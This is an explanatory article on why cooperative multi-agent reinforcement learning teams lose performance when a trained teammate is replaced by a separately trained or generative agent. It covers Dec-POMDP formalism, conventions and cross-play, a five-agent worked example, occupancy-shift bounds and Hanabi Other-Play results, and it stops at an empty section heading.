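# Why coordination fails when learned teammates are replaced by generative agents

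## How trained teammates come to depend on one another

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. An agent is any program that observes something and picks an action, such as a player in a card game, a controller for part of a power grid, or a language model that writes one part of a joint answer. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Agents that train together keep adjusting to each other throughout training. If someone later replaces one of them with a policy that never trained with the rest, the remaining agents keep the habits they formed around their old teammate. The team may then do worse, even if the substitute is good at the task.

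### One reward, several partial views

Such a team is usually modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which agents act separately, each has a partial view, and all share one reward. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) uses the example of robots that search a house for a lost object, such as a remote control. At every step, each robot stays in its room or tries to move to a neighbouring one. Moving uses energy and sometimes fails. A robot in the same room as the remote detects it with some probability, and a signal that all the robots can see then comes on. The robots have no other way to communicate. This search is a Dec-POMDP if each robot also knows its own room but nobody else's, and the whole team receives a single reward that is high when the search is quick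 and uses little energy.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the model with nine parts. $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of agents, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states (where every robot and the remote are, and whether the signal is on). $\mathbb{A}_i$ and $\mathbb{O}_i$ are the sets of actions and observations available to agent $i$. $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ is the probability that state $s$ changes to state $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, which consists of one action per agent. $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the shared reward, and $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the agents receive the observations $\mathbf{o}$ after taking $\mathbf{a}$ and reaching $s'$. $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

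No agent sees the state, so it pays to remember. A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ therefore gives the probability of each action in the light of the agent's whole history $h_i$ of actions and observations. The team's joint policy is the product of the individual ones,

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

and its expected return is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average:

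$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

Each agent draws its action independently, so if two robots never search the same room twice, their coordination must come from their policies or from something both have observed.

Finding the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for all but tiny problems, because in the worst case the computation grows roughly doubly exponentially. Engineers instead train neural networks and settle for a good policy. Most often, Amato writes, they use centralised training for decentralised execution, in which the algorithm can use any information during training, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but each agent afterwards acts only on its own observations. When all the agents learn together in the same copy of the task, this is called self-play. Self-play trains the agents to raise $J(\pi)$, the score of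 this team with these members, which includes no term for how well any of them would do with other teammates.

### Why a teammate is part of the environment

Take the position of a single agent $i$ and hold its teammates' policies fixed. Write $a_{-i}$ for the teammates' actions and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies, and assume for a moment that everyone sees the state. The world that agent $i$ deals with then has these transitions and rewards:

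$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

$$R_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, R(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Both are averages over what the teammates might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. Suppose the remote is in the study, and any robot that enters the study is sure to find it. One robot is at the far end of the house, and a second is next door to the study. If the second robot enters with probability 0.9, then from the first robot's perspective the signal comes on at the next step with probability 0.9. If a substitute enters with probability 0.2 instead, that probability drops to 0.2. The first robot is then in a different environment, even though the rules of the task, $T$ and $R$, have not changed.

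Partial views complicate the bookkeeping without changing the point. Oliehoek and colleagues add the teammates' histories to the hidden part of the state, and agent $i$ then faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose transition probability is

$$\Big[\sum_{o_i} O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')\Big]\; T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})\; \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i}).$$

The first two factors come from the task and the last comes from the teammates, so replacing teammates changes only the last. Agent $i$'s best response to its teammates is the policy that earns the most reward in this single-agent problem. That policy may no longer be a best response once the last factor changes.

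What an agent learns depends on its teammates' habits, whether or not anyone models them. In independent Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, each agent estimates the value of its own actions as if it were alone. Amato writes these values as averages over the joint actions and histories that occurred in training, weighted by frequency. A high value for "search the west wing" may therefore reflect the house or the partner's habits. The network stores the two mixed together, and neither is updated after training stops.

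### Conventions, and how to measure them

A team can often solve its task in several equally good ways, as long as everyone picks the same one. The shared choice is called a convention. The term goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes his idea of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. The standard example is driving on the right, which *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) notes is useful because it lets cars avoid each other without any driver knowing where the others are going.

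A greeting shows how to put numbers on this. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, imagine two chess players who each offer either a handshake or a fist bump, with a reward of 1 if the gestures match and −1 if they don't. One pair has trained itself to shake hands, another to bump fists. Each pair scores 1. That is its self-play score, the result of a team whose members trained together. Seat a hand-shaker opposite a fist-bumper and the result is −1. That is a cross-play score, the result of a team assembled from separate training runs. For two joint policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in a two-player game it is the average over both ways of mixing them,

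$$XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big),$$

where the upper index marks the seat. With many training runs the scores fill a square table, the cross-play matrix, with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, read a large gap between the two averages as a sign that agents lean on arbitrary conventions from training. They first discard training methods whose self-play score is too low, so that plain incompetence doesn't pass for mismatch.

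Mismatch can also be partial. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a signalling game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of the letters A to D. Bob guesses the number, for 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. One pair might code the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 as A, B, C, D and another as A, C, B, D, and each pair would earn 1 point a round. If Alice from one pair plays with Bob from the other, and Bob keeps his old code, he gets 1 and 4 right and 2 and 3 wrong, so the score averages zero even though neither player has become less skilled. You couldn't tell from the score alone which two letters caused the drop. Fukushima and Puphal stress this limit of cross-play, in which a drop shows that some convention existed but not what it was or where in the game it operated.

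Trained teammates can come to depend on one another even when their training works as intended. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with ten levers in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine because that gives the team the maximum score. But two players trained separately will choose the same one only one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. They would have scored 0.9 with the tenth lever, the only one that a stranger could also single out, but training for the best self-play score never selects it.

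The study of cooperation with unfamiliar teammates is called ad hoc teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define it as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. Joint training, by contrast, requires designers to know all the teammates in advance, as Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) note in *RECOLLAB*. In the closely related problem of zero-shot coordination, posed by Hu and colleagues, partners can't adjust their policies once they meet, but each has trained to work with strangers. Agents that remain after a teammate is replaced usually lack even that preparation.

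### From one changed action to a failing team

Suppose the house in the earlier example has two wings, and two robots trained together have learned to split the search, with the first taking the west wing and the second the east. If the signal is still off when both have finished, each searches its own wing again, because detection sometimes fails. Now somebody replaces the second robot with a competent searcher from elsewhere that happens to start in the west, so both robots start in the west wing while the remote is in the east.

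1. The substitute acts differently. It turns west where the old partner turned east.
2. The first robot's observations change. It can't see the other robot, but nobody is in the east wing, and so the signal stays off at a point when in training it had usually come on.
3. The first robot gives a response that it learned for other circumstances. With the old partner, a signal that stayed off called for a second pass through the west wing, since the east was in good hands. It makes that second pass now, and wastes it.
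4. The team arrives in situations that training hardly contained: the search has run to twice its normal length, and both robots are still in the west. Training had little occasion to correct the network's outputs for such a history. Deep networks often behave unpredictably on inputs they have not met before, as Ni and colleagues note, and they count this among the causes of coordination failure.
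5. Actions chosen there lead to situations that are stranger still. In a larger team the other robots' observations shift as well, and agents that never meet the substitute can start to make mistakes.

The general name for what happens from the second step on is distribution shift, a difference between the data an agent trained on and the data it meets in use. One can state it for the team as a whole with the notion of occupancy, which records how often each situation arises when a given team acts, with later steps discounted:

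$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Changing one factor of the joint policy $\pi$ can change $d^{\pi}$ for every agent. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in teams of language models, where the "situation" is the text the agents have written so far.

A team can lose without the whole chain occurring. In the greeting game, the agents observe nothing before acting, so they never receive unfamiliar input, but the mixed pair still gets −1. Some substitutions don't start the chain at all. A newcomer that searches the east wing in a different order may leave the first robot's best course unchanged. *Who Needs to Know?* (2023) formalizes this by grouping teammates' policies into classes, where all the policies in a class have the same best responses. An agent that is well adapted to its teammate stays well adapted if the replacement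 comes from the same class. If the newcomer also searches faster, the score goes up.

Memory could also, in principle, help an agent avoid this dependence, because the agent could infer from its whole history what kind of partner it has. Sriraman and colleagues use recurrent networks for this purpose, but they train the networks against a population of partners, while ordinary self-play supplies only one.

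### What can take the empty place

Substitutes differ in how they arrive at an action.

- A separately trained policy comes from another run of joint training, sometimes with nothing changed but the random seed. It computes its action from its history just as the old teammate did, under whatever conventions its own run produced.
- A behaviour clone is a network fitted to recorded play, often by people. It gives high probability to the actions that the recorded players tended to take in similar situations.
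- A latent-variable partner model first draws a set of hidden numbers that stand for a style of play, then produces actions in that style. A new draw gives a new partner, which is how *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) obtains novel partners for training.
- A world-model agent predicts where candidate sequences of actions would lead, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans afresh at the next step. Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) build their agents this way in *MetaMind*.
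- A language model reads a text and samples a continuation piece by piece. In the teams that Xie and colleagues study, the resulting message is the action, and it joins the shared text that the next agent reads.

Clones, latent-variable models and language models are strictly generative agents because they sample their actions from a model of behaviour. A world-model agent instead plans its actions using a model that mainly covers how the task unfolds. A separately trained policy needs neither kind of model. These differences affect how far cross-play results apply to each substitute, because the standard test, as Wolski and colleagues describe it, pairs runs of a single training method that differ only in their seed. Generative substitutes can also have incompatible conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes two language models that assign roles at a narrow bridge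 in incompatible ways. A clone of human play can also have trouble because it learned from recordings of people playing with each other. When paired with a trained agent, it too may end up in situations that its recordings don't cover.

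## A five-agent game that shows how losses grow

Whether replacing two agents lowers a team's score by about twice as much as replacing one depends on how the task turns individual choices into a score. This is easiest to see in a game small enough to work out by hand. Five agents each choose A or B once, all at the same time. In training together, all five learned to always choose A, which earns them the full score of 1. Suppose we then replace $k$ of them. The others keep choosing A because they observe nothing that could tell them about the change.

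### Three scoring rules

Under a unanimity rule, the team scores 1 if all five agents choose A and 0 otherwise. Suppose each substitute chooses A with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. With $k$ substitutes, the expected score is $0.9^k$, which falls from 0.90 with one substitute to 0.59 with five. Each added substitute lowers the expected score by a tenth of its current value, so the first lowers it by 0.10 and the fifth by only 0.07.

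In some tasks, one member's mistake can spoil the whole team's work. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a combat game between teams of five in which one fighter, the Hunter, can stun an enemy for four turns. Any damage ends the stun early, so the whole team has to stop shooting at that enemy, and a single newcomer that keeps shooting is enough to free it.

Under a majority rule, the team scores 1 if at least three agents choose A and 0 otherwise. Suppose the substitutes always choose B. The score stays at 1 with one or two substitutes, drops to 0 with the third, and remains there with any more. Someone who tested one substitute and then two would see no sign of the coming loss.

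A hunting task in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022) has a similar threshold. Four predators of different strengths chase prey on a grid, and catching a prey of strength 5 takes predators whose strengths total at least 5. Predators with strengths 1, 1, 1 and 2 have exactly enough. If a predator of strength 1 replaces the one of strength 2, the attempt fails, and the whole team can receive a penalty for trying. The section on power-grid control covers whether that case has such a threshold.

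Under a matching rule, the score is the share of pairs that made the same choice, and the substitutes again always choose B. Five agents form ten pairs. The remaining agents all match each other and so do the substitutes, but no remaining agent matches a substitute, which gives

$$J_k = \frac{\binom{k}{2} + \binom{5-k}{2}}{10}.$$

One substitute matches none of the four old members, which leaves six matching pairs out of ten and a score of 0.6. With two substitutes, the score falls to 0.4, because the substitutes match each other and the three old members form three matching pairs. The score stays at 0.4 with three substitutes, rises to 0.6 with four, and returns to 1 with five, when the whole team shares the substitutes' convention.

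| Substitutes | Unanimity (each picks A with probability 0.9) | Majority (each picks B) | Matching (each picks B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0 | 1 |

The recovery in the last column happens only if the substitutes are compatible with each other. If five newcomers each settled on A or B by coin toss, only half of their pairs would match on average.

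Separately trained policies behave somewhat like this. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) compares self-play with cross-play between random seeds for five algorithms, on StarCraft battles and simple simulations of moving particles. Self-play scores were higher overall. The researchers picked tasks where the difference was significant because they needed tasks with conventions, so the comparison shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

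### Splitting the drop in two

One substitute lowers the score by 0.1 under the unanimity rule and by 0.4 under the matching rule. The four remaining agents could restore the full score under matching by switching to B, but under unanimity they can do nothing about an unreliable substitute.

To separate the two, write $J_0$ for the original score and $J_k$ for the actual score with $k$ substitutes. Write $J_k^*$ for the best score that the remaining agents could reach if they adapted perfectly to the substitutes, while the substitutes kept their policies. Adding and subtracting $J_k^*$ gives

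$$J_0 - J_k = \underbrace{(J_0 - J_k^*)}_{\text{loss from the substitute}} + \underbrace{(J_k^* - J_k)}_{\text{loss from mismatch}}.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any task. With one substitute under the unanimity rule, $J_1^*$ is 0.9, because the team still needs five A's and the substitute supplies an A only nine times in ten. The loss from the substitute is 0.1 and the loss from mismatch is 0. With one substitute under the matching rule, $J_1^*$ is 1, so the loss from the substitute is 0 and the loss from mismatch is 0.4. Retraining the other four agents would recover all of the loss from mismatch but none of the loss from the substitute.

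Under the majority rule, if three substitutes always choose B, the two remaining agents can supply at most two A's, too few for a majority. The substitutes cause the entire loss, although to an outside observer it looks like a collapse of coordination.

The loss from mismatch can never be negative, because $J_k^*$ is the maximum over options that include carrying on as before, but the loss from the substitute can be. Suppose a team scores 0.8 before the replacement, could score 1 with a more capable substitute if it adapted, and actually scores 0.85. The substitute's ability adds 0.2 and mismatch takes away 0.15, for a net gain of 0.05. A higher score after a replacement therefore does not prove that the team has adapted.

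Researchers on ad hoc teamwork already use the second term. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) calls it cooperative regret and defines it as the score that given teammates would earn with their best possible partner minus the score they earn with the partner they have. Its training method alternates between generating teammates with whom an agent has high regret and training the agent to reduce that regret.

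Some regret may be impossible to remove by training in advance. In an example from the same work, two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they fetch different ones. One possible teammate always fetches the first object and another always fetches the second. An agent that fetches the first object with probability $p$ has a regret of $p$ with the first teammate and $1-p$ with the second. The two regrets add up to 1 for every $p$, and in a one-step task the agent cannot find out which teammate it has.

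The split doesn't show which agents caused the loss, though. Wang, Rahman and colleagues point out that a teammate can be competent in every situation its ideal partner would lead to and incompetent everywhere else. Such a substitute scores high with its ideal partner, so the formula attributes little of the loss to the substitute and nearly all of it to mismatch, even though much of the damage comes from the substitute's own bad play in other situations. The researchers worry that their generator could learn to produce such teammates. A clone of recorded play could end up similar by accident, because its recordings have gaps. Loss from mismatch is best read as the part that the remaining agents could remove by adapting.

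$J_k^*$ is obvious here, but in most tasks it has to be estimated. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) trains an approximate best response and divides the actual score by that partner's score. In the five-agent game, this ratio would be 1 under the unanimity rule and 0.6 under the matching rule. The section on measurement covers how far such estimates can be trusted.

### What happens over many steps

The game so far lasts one step, so nobody can run into an unfamiliar situation. Suppose instead that an episode has 50 steps and that at every step each substitute has a 1% chance of doing something that takes the team out of the situations it knows. If these chances are independent, the share of episodes in which it never happens is

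$$0.99^{50k},$$

or 61% with one substitute, 37% with two and 22% with three. A policy that does the expected thing 99% of the time sounds like a near-perfect copy of the old teammate, but it still disturbs about two episodes in five.

How much the team loses from a disturbance depends on whether it can recover. Suppose there is one substitute, and each step earns 1 point until the first disturbance and nothing afterwards. The team then loses an average of 10.9 of 50 points in a 50-step episode and 37.2 of 100 in a 100-step episode, so doubling the length more than triples the loss. If the team instead recovers after a single lost step, the average losses are 0.5 and 1 point, and doubling the length only doubles the loss.

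The same contrast appears in the theory of imitation learning, which studies how well a network can copy an expert from recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reviews an older analysis in which a clone's loss can grow with the square of the episode's length when every step carries a reward. Early deviations lead the clone to states where it imitates the expert less well, so it deviates further. The paper uses a recoverability parameter to describe how repairable mistakes are. This parameter is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When it is small, methods that let the learner ask the expert for corrections during practice reduce this growth to linear.

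Their own result is more favourable to clones. They train a network with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the action that the expert took. If the expert never randomises, one network covers all time steps, and the total reward stays within a fixed range, their bound on the clone's loss doesn't depend on the episode's length. They analyse entire episodes, and the chance that the clone deviates from the expert anywhere in an episode shrinks as the number of recorded episodes grows. The constant 1% assumed in the calculation above may therefore not hold with good training data, because the error per step may fall as recordings get longer. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's loss relative to the expert, measured on a scale that didn't depend on length, stayed level or fell slightly as episodes got longer.

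For experts that do randomise, which presumably includes most people, the quadratic growth is unavoidable in general if rewards accumulate step by step. However, Foster and colleagues show that a condition similar to recoverability restores linear growth.

A clone fitted to recordings of the old teammate playing with the team it will join faces the problem that Foster and colleagues analyse, at least if it observes the full state. Their guarantee doesn't carry over to a clone fitted to recordings of people playing with each other, because new teammates amount to a new environment.

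### A ceiling on the shift

The 1% figure was made up. A more general approach is to bound how far the team's occupancy can move, given how differently the substitute acts. Jin and Montana (2025) prove a bound of this type in *Partial Action Replacement*. They study offline learning, where agents learn from fixed recordings and can't try anything out. The recordings contain few of the possible joint actions, which number 32 for five agents with two actions each and 1,024 for ten. Jin and Montana therefore change only some agents' actions when they estimate values, and keep the other agents' actions as recorded. The mathematics is the same if the changed agents are substitutes.

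The bound uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let $\mu_i$ be the old policy of agent $i$, $\pi_i$ the substitute's policy, and $S$ the set of replaced agents. Write $d^{(S)}$ for the team's occupancy after the replacement and $d^{(\varnothing)}$ for its occupancy before. Then

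$$\mathrm{TV}\big(d^{(S)}, d^{(\varnothing)}\big) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{TV}(\pi_i, \mu_i).$$

The distance between two policies is measured in the state where they differ most. If the old agent always chose A in that state and its substitute chooses A with probability 0.9, the distance is 0.1.

The proof goes as follows.

1. Occupancy satisfies $d = (1-\gamma)\,d_0 + \gamma\, d P$, where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transitions under the team's policy. Subtract the equation for the old team from that for the new one. The gap between them consists of the earlier gap carried forward and shrunk by $\gamma$, plus a fresh gap because the new team acts differently. Adding up the fresh gaps over time gives the factor $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$.
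2. The fresh gap is no larger than the distance between the two teams' joint actions. The rules of the task are unchanged, so the same joint action in the same state has the same consequences for both teams.
3. The distance between the joint actions is at most the sum of the individual distances. To see this, swap the agents one at a time, and note that each swap adds at most that agent's own distance. With five substitutes under the unanimity rule, the joint distance is $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$, while the sum is 0.5.

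Suppose each substitute is at a distance of 0.02 from the agent it replaces. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound multiplies this distance by 9, so one substitute can move the occupancy by at most 0.18 and five by at most 0.90. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 99, and the limit for one substitute is 1.98. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so this limit is uninformative. For the bound to be informative at that discount, one substitute would need a distance below about 0.01, and five would need to average below about 0.002 each. Long tasks call for a $\gamma$ close to 1, so the bound is least informative for the tasks in which small deviations have the most time to accumulate.

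#### The independence assumption

The third step of the proof works only if the agents draw their actions independently once the state is given. This fails if two agents watch the same coin and both choose A on heads and B on tails. Each appears to pick at random, but independent random picks would disagree half the time, and these two never disagree. Jin and Montana extend the bound to such teams by adding a term $\kappa$ to the sum, defined as the largest distance, over all states, between the team's actual joint behaviour and that of independent agents with the same individual habits. For the coin-watchers $\kappa$ is 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this adds 4.5 to the bound, which makes it useless.

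Memory can create the same problem. If two agents both remember and act on a signal that has since turned off, their actions are correlated given the current state alone. This correlation disappears if the state includes the agents' histories, as in the previous section's single-agent view.

Experiments by Jin and Montana fit the idea that independence matters, at least for learning from recordings. They compared a method that changes one agent's action at a time with one that changes all agents' actions together. On recordings of random behaviour in a simulated navigation task, the one-at-a-time method scored 77.7 and the joint method scored 62.2. On recordings of coordinated experts, the scores were 97.2 and 112, respectively. Random and expert recordings differ in quality as well as in correlation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of independence. The experiments also tested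 how agents learn, without replacing a team member during play.

#### Why a linear limit doesn't mean linear losses

The limit for three substitutes is three times the limit for one, provided they all differ equally from the agents they replace. Jin and Montana sometimes describe the shift itself as growing in proportion to the number of changed agents, but they prove only that its upper limit grows this way. The shift could stay below that limit without growing proportionally.

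The five-agent game supplies some. For rewards between 0 and 1, reasoning like that in the proof gives a companion limit on the drop in score. If the score is the discounted average reward, the drop is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{TV}(\pi_i, \mu_i).$$

A one-step game corresponds to $\gamma = 0$, so the drop can't exceed the sum of the distances. Under the unanimity rule, this limit is 0.1 per substitute. The actual drops are 0.10, 0.19, 0.27, 0.34 and 0.41. The first equals the limit, and the rest fall increasingly below it. Under the other two rules, each substitute is at a distance of 1 from its predecessor, so the limit allows a total loss even with one substitute. In the majority game, the team loses nothing until the third substitute. In the matching game, it loses 0.4 with one substitute and nothing with five.

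With $\gamma = 0$, the bound on the shift in occupancy is zero, which is correct because every team starts and ends in the same situation. The matching team still loses 0.4, so a small shift in occupancy doesn't guarantee a small loss. Any bound on the loss must also account for the actions.

The bound is also loose because it uses the worst state. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) contains an earlier single-agent bound, with the same factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, that averages the distance over the states the old policy visits. Suppose a substitute differs from the old teammate by 0.5 in a situation that makes up 2% of the old team's occupancy, and agrees with it everywhere else. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case version gives 4.5, which is too large to be informative, while the averaged version gives 0.09. The averaged version also applies to a team if we treat the joint action as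 the action of one large agent. It then needs the independence assumption only to break the joint distance into a sum over members.

The limits get looser again when they are extended from occupancy to the errors in a learned value function, which Jin and Montana ultimately want to control. The factor in front of the sum is then $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 360 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With true values between −10 and 10, a distance of 0.02 for one agent allows an error of 7.2, plus two further error terms. In a follow-up, Jin and Montana (2026), *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL*, a learned rule determines how many agents' actions to change in each state, and the limit grows with the expected number changed. The analysis of language-model teams by Xie and colleagues, discussed in a later section, has a penalty that is quadratic rather than linear and comes from training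 on outdated rollouts (recorded runs of an earlier version of the team).

### When some members matter more than others

The sum over replaced agents gives a distance of 0.02 the same weight for every agent, but real teams often have members that are harder to do without. In Hawili and colleagues' combat game, the Priest is the only one of the five classes that can heal, so a worse Priest affects every fighter's survival.

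Mahajan and colleagues build such differences into a bound on substitution. They describe each agent by a capability vector with $d$ entries, for things like speed or accuracy, and each agent also has an influence weight $a_i$. The weights add up to 1 and measure how strongly each agent affects the team's rewards and the course of events. Let $V^*_{\mathcal{T}}$ be the best score that a team with capabilities $\mathcal{T}$ could possibly reach. Replace agent $i$ with one whose capabilities differ by at most $\epsilon_C$ in any entry, leave its influence weight as it was, and call the new team's capabilities $\mathcal{T}'$. Then

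$$\big|V^*_{\mathcal{T}'} - V^*_{\mathcal{T}}\big| \;\le\; \frac{(s_{\max} + \gamma\, d\, V_{\mathrm{mid}})\; a_i\, \epsilon_C}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $s_{\max}$ caps how much capabilities can affect the immediate reward, and $V_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is half of the highest optimal value in any state. Only the product $a_i \epsilon_C$ is specific to the replaced agent. In a team of five equals, every $a_i$ is 0.2. If one agent has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, the limit for the same change in capability is six times as high for the first agent as for any of the others, so the number of substitutes is a poor guide to the possible loss in such a team.

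The bound assumes that rewards and transitions are weighted sums of the agents' capabilities. The unanimity game breaks this assumption. If we treat an agent's reliability as a capability, the team's score is the product of five reliabilities, so each agent's contribution depends on all the others. Mahajan and colleagues also consider rewards that multiply capabilities in this way. Their limit on how much changing one agent can change the reward then contains a factor that rises from 1, when no capabilities are multiplied together, to 129, when up to five are. They note that this, too, is only an upper limit, but they take it as a hint of why generalisation gets hard when only the right combination of capabilities earns a large reward.

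They checked several of their bounds on a foraging task where four agents with different uses for four kinds of fruit move around a small grid. The measured gaps stayed within the bounds when the team changed, when a changed team kept the old policy, and when the team lost a member. The bound for keeping the old policy was fairly close to the measured gap. All four agents changed at once in the first two tests, so the results support the formula for replacing a single agent only indirectly.

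This bound depends on what the newcomer is able to do, not on its habits. Both values in the formula assume that the whole team, including the newcomer, plays as well as its capabilities permit. In the five-agent game under the matching rule, every agent is equally able to choose A or B, so $\epsilon_C$ is 0 and the bound allows no change in the best possible score. That score is still 1, but the team with one substitute scores 0.6. A second theorem by Mahajan and colleagues gives a limit twice as high for the loss from keeping the old team's optimal policy after capabilities change. It assumes that the newcomer follows its part of the old policy, so it doesn't cover a substitute that always chooses B.

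## Card games in which separately trained partners fail together

In the card game Hanabi, equally able players have lost points because their habits differed, as in the matching game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. The cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to stack each colour in rising order. Each card placed earns a point, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint from a small shared supply to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. Discarding restores a hint. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and the game ends when the lives or the deck run out.

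### How a hint gets a private meaning

A hint gives literal information, for instance that the second and fourth cards are white. The choice of hint is also informative, because the player could have given a different one. Suppose that early in training one agent happens to hint white slightly more often when its partner's first card is useless. The partner then scores slightly better by discarding that card after a white hint, which makes the hint more useful in that situation. The two habits reinforce each other until a white hint means "discard your first card". Any other colour could have acquired this meaning, because swapping the colours doesn't change the rules. A strategy can therefore have up to 119 equivalents that differ only in their colour labels and get the same self-play score, and chance events in training determine which one the agents learn.

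Hu and colleagues found that two of their trained agents gave the same hint different meanings. One hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, and the other took that hint as an instruction to play its second card.

We call the first agent Alice and the second Bob, and the fifth colour is white. Bob's first card is a red 1 that the team no longer needs, so Alice hints white to tell him to discard it. The hint shows Bob which of his cards are white, but under the code that earned him points in training, it also means he should play his second card. The card he plays is a blue 4, and the blue stack has only reached 1. The team loses a life and a useful card, and Bob still holds the red 1. Later, Bob sees that Alice could safely play her second card, a white 2, so he hints white. Alice follows the code that earned her points in training and discards her first card.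 If that card was a 5, the team can no longer score 25, because each colour has only one 5.

### Shuffling the colours

To measure this failure, Hu and colleagues trained agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best-scoring learning method for Hanabi. Agents trained with a variant, SAD + AUX, also learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, discardable or unknown. The researchers trained twelve models per method, using four network designs with three random seeds each. Every pair of different models from the same method played 10,000 games together, so partners differed in seed, network design or both.

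They then trained both versions again with Other-Play, which changes what the agents see. In every training game, each agent gets its own random shuffle of the colour names, so a card that is white to Alice may be blue to Bob. A code that singles out white stops working, because Alice's white hint reaches Bob as a hint about a random colour. If $\Phi$ is the set of all 120 colour shuffles, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy seen through the shuffle $\phi$, training maximises

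$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where ordinary self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The plain SAD agents scored about 24 with the partners they had trained with, but lost more than 21 points on average when they changed partners. Colour shuffling recovered about 13 points with almost no loss in self-play. The prediction task alone recovered 15, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on literal information and confident predictions.

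Shuffling the colours removes only codes that treat one colour differently from another. One SAD + Other-Play agent, the worst partner for the best model in its group, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling can't remove that code. Shuffling the numbers wouldn't help, because a 1 has to be played before a 2. Shuffling the colours also helped the simplest networks most, and cross-play scores dropped as more complex networks developed different strategies.

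Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with partners that differed from it only in seed, so its score with those partners was a poor predictor of its score with people.

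### Symmetries that nobody has to supply

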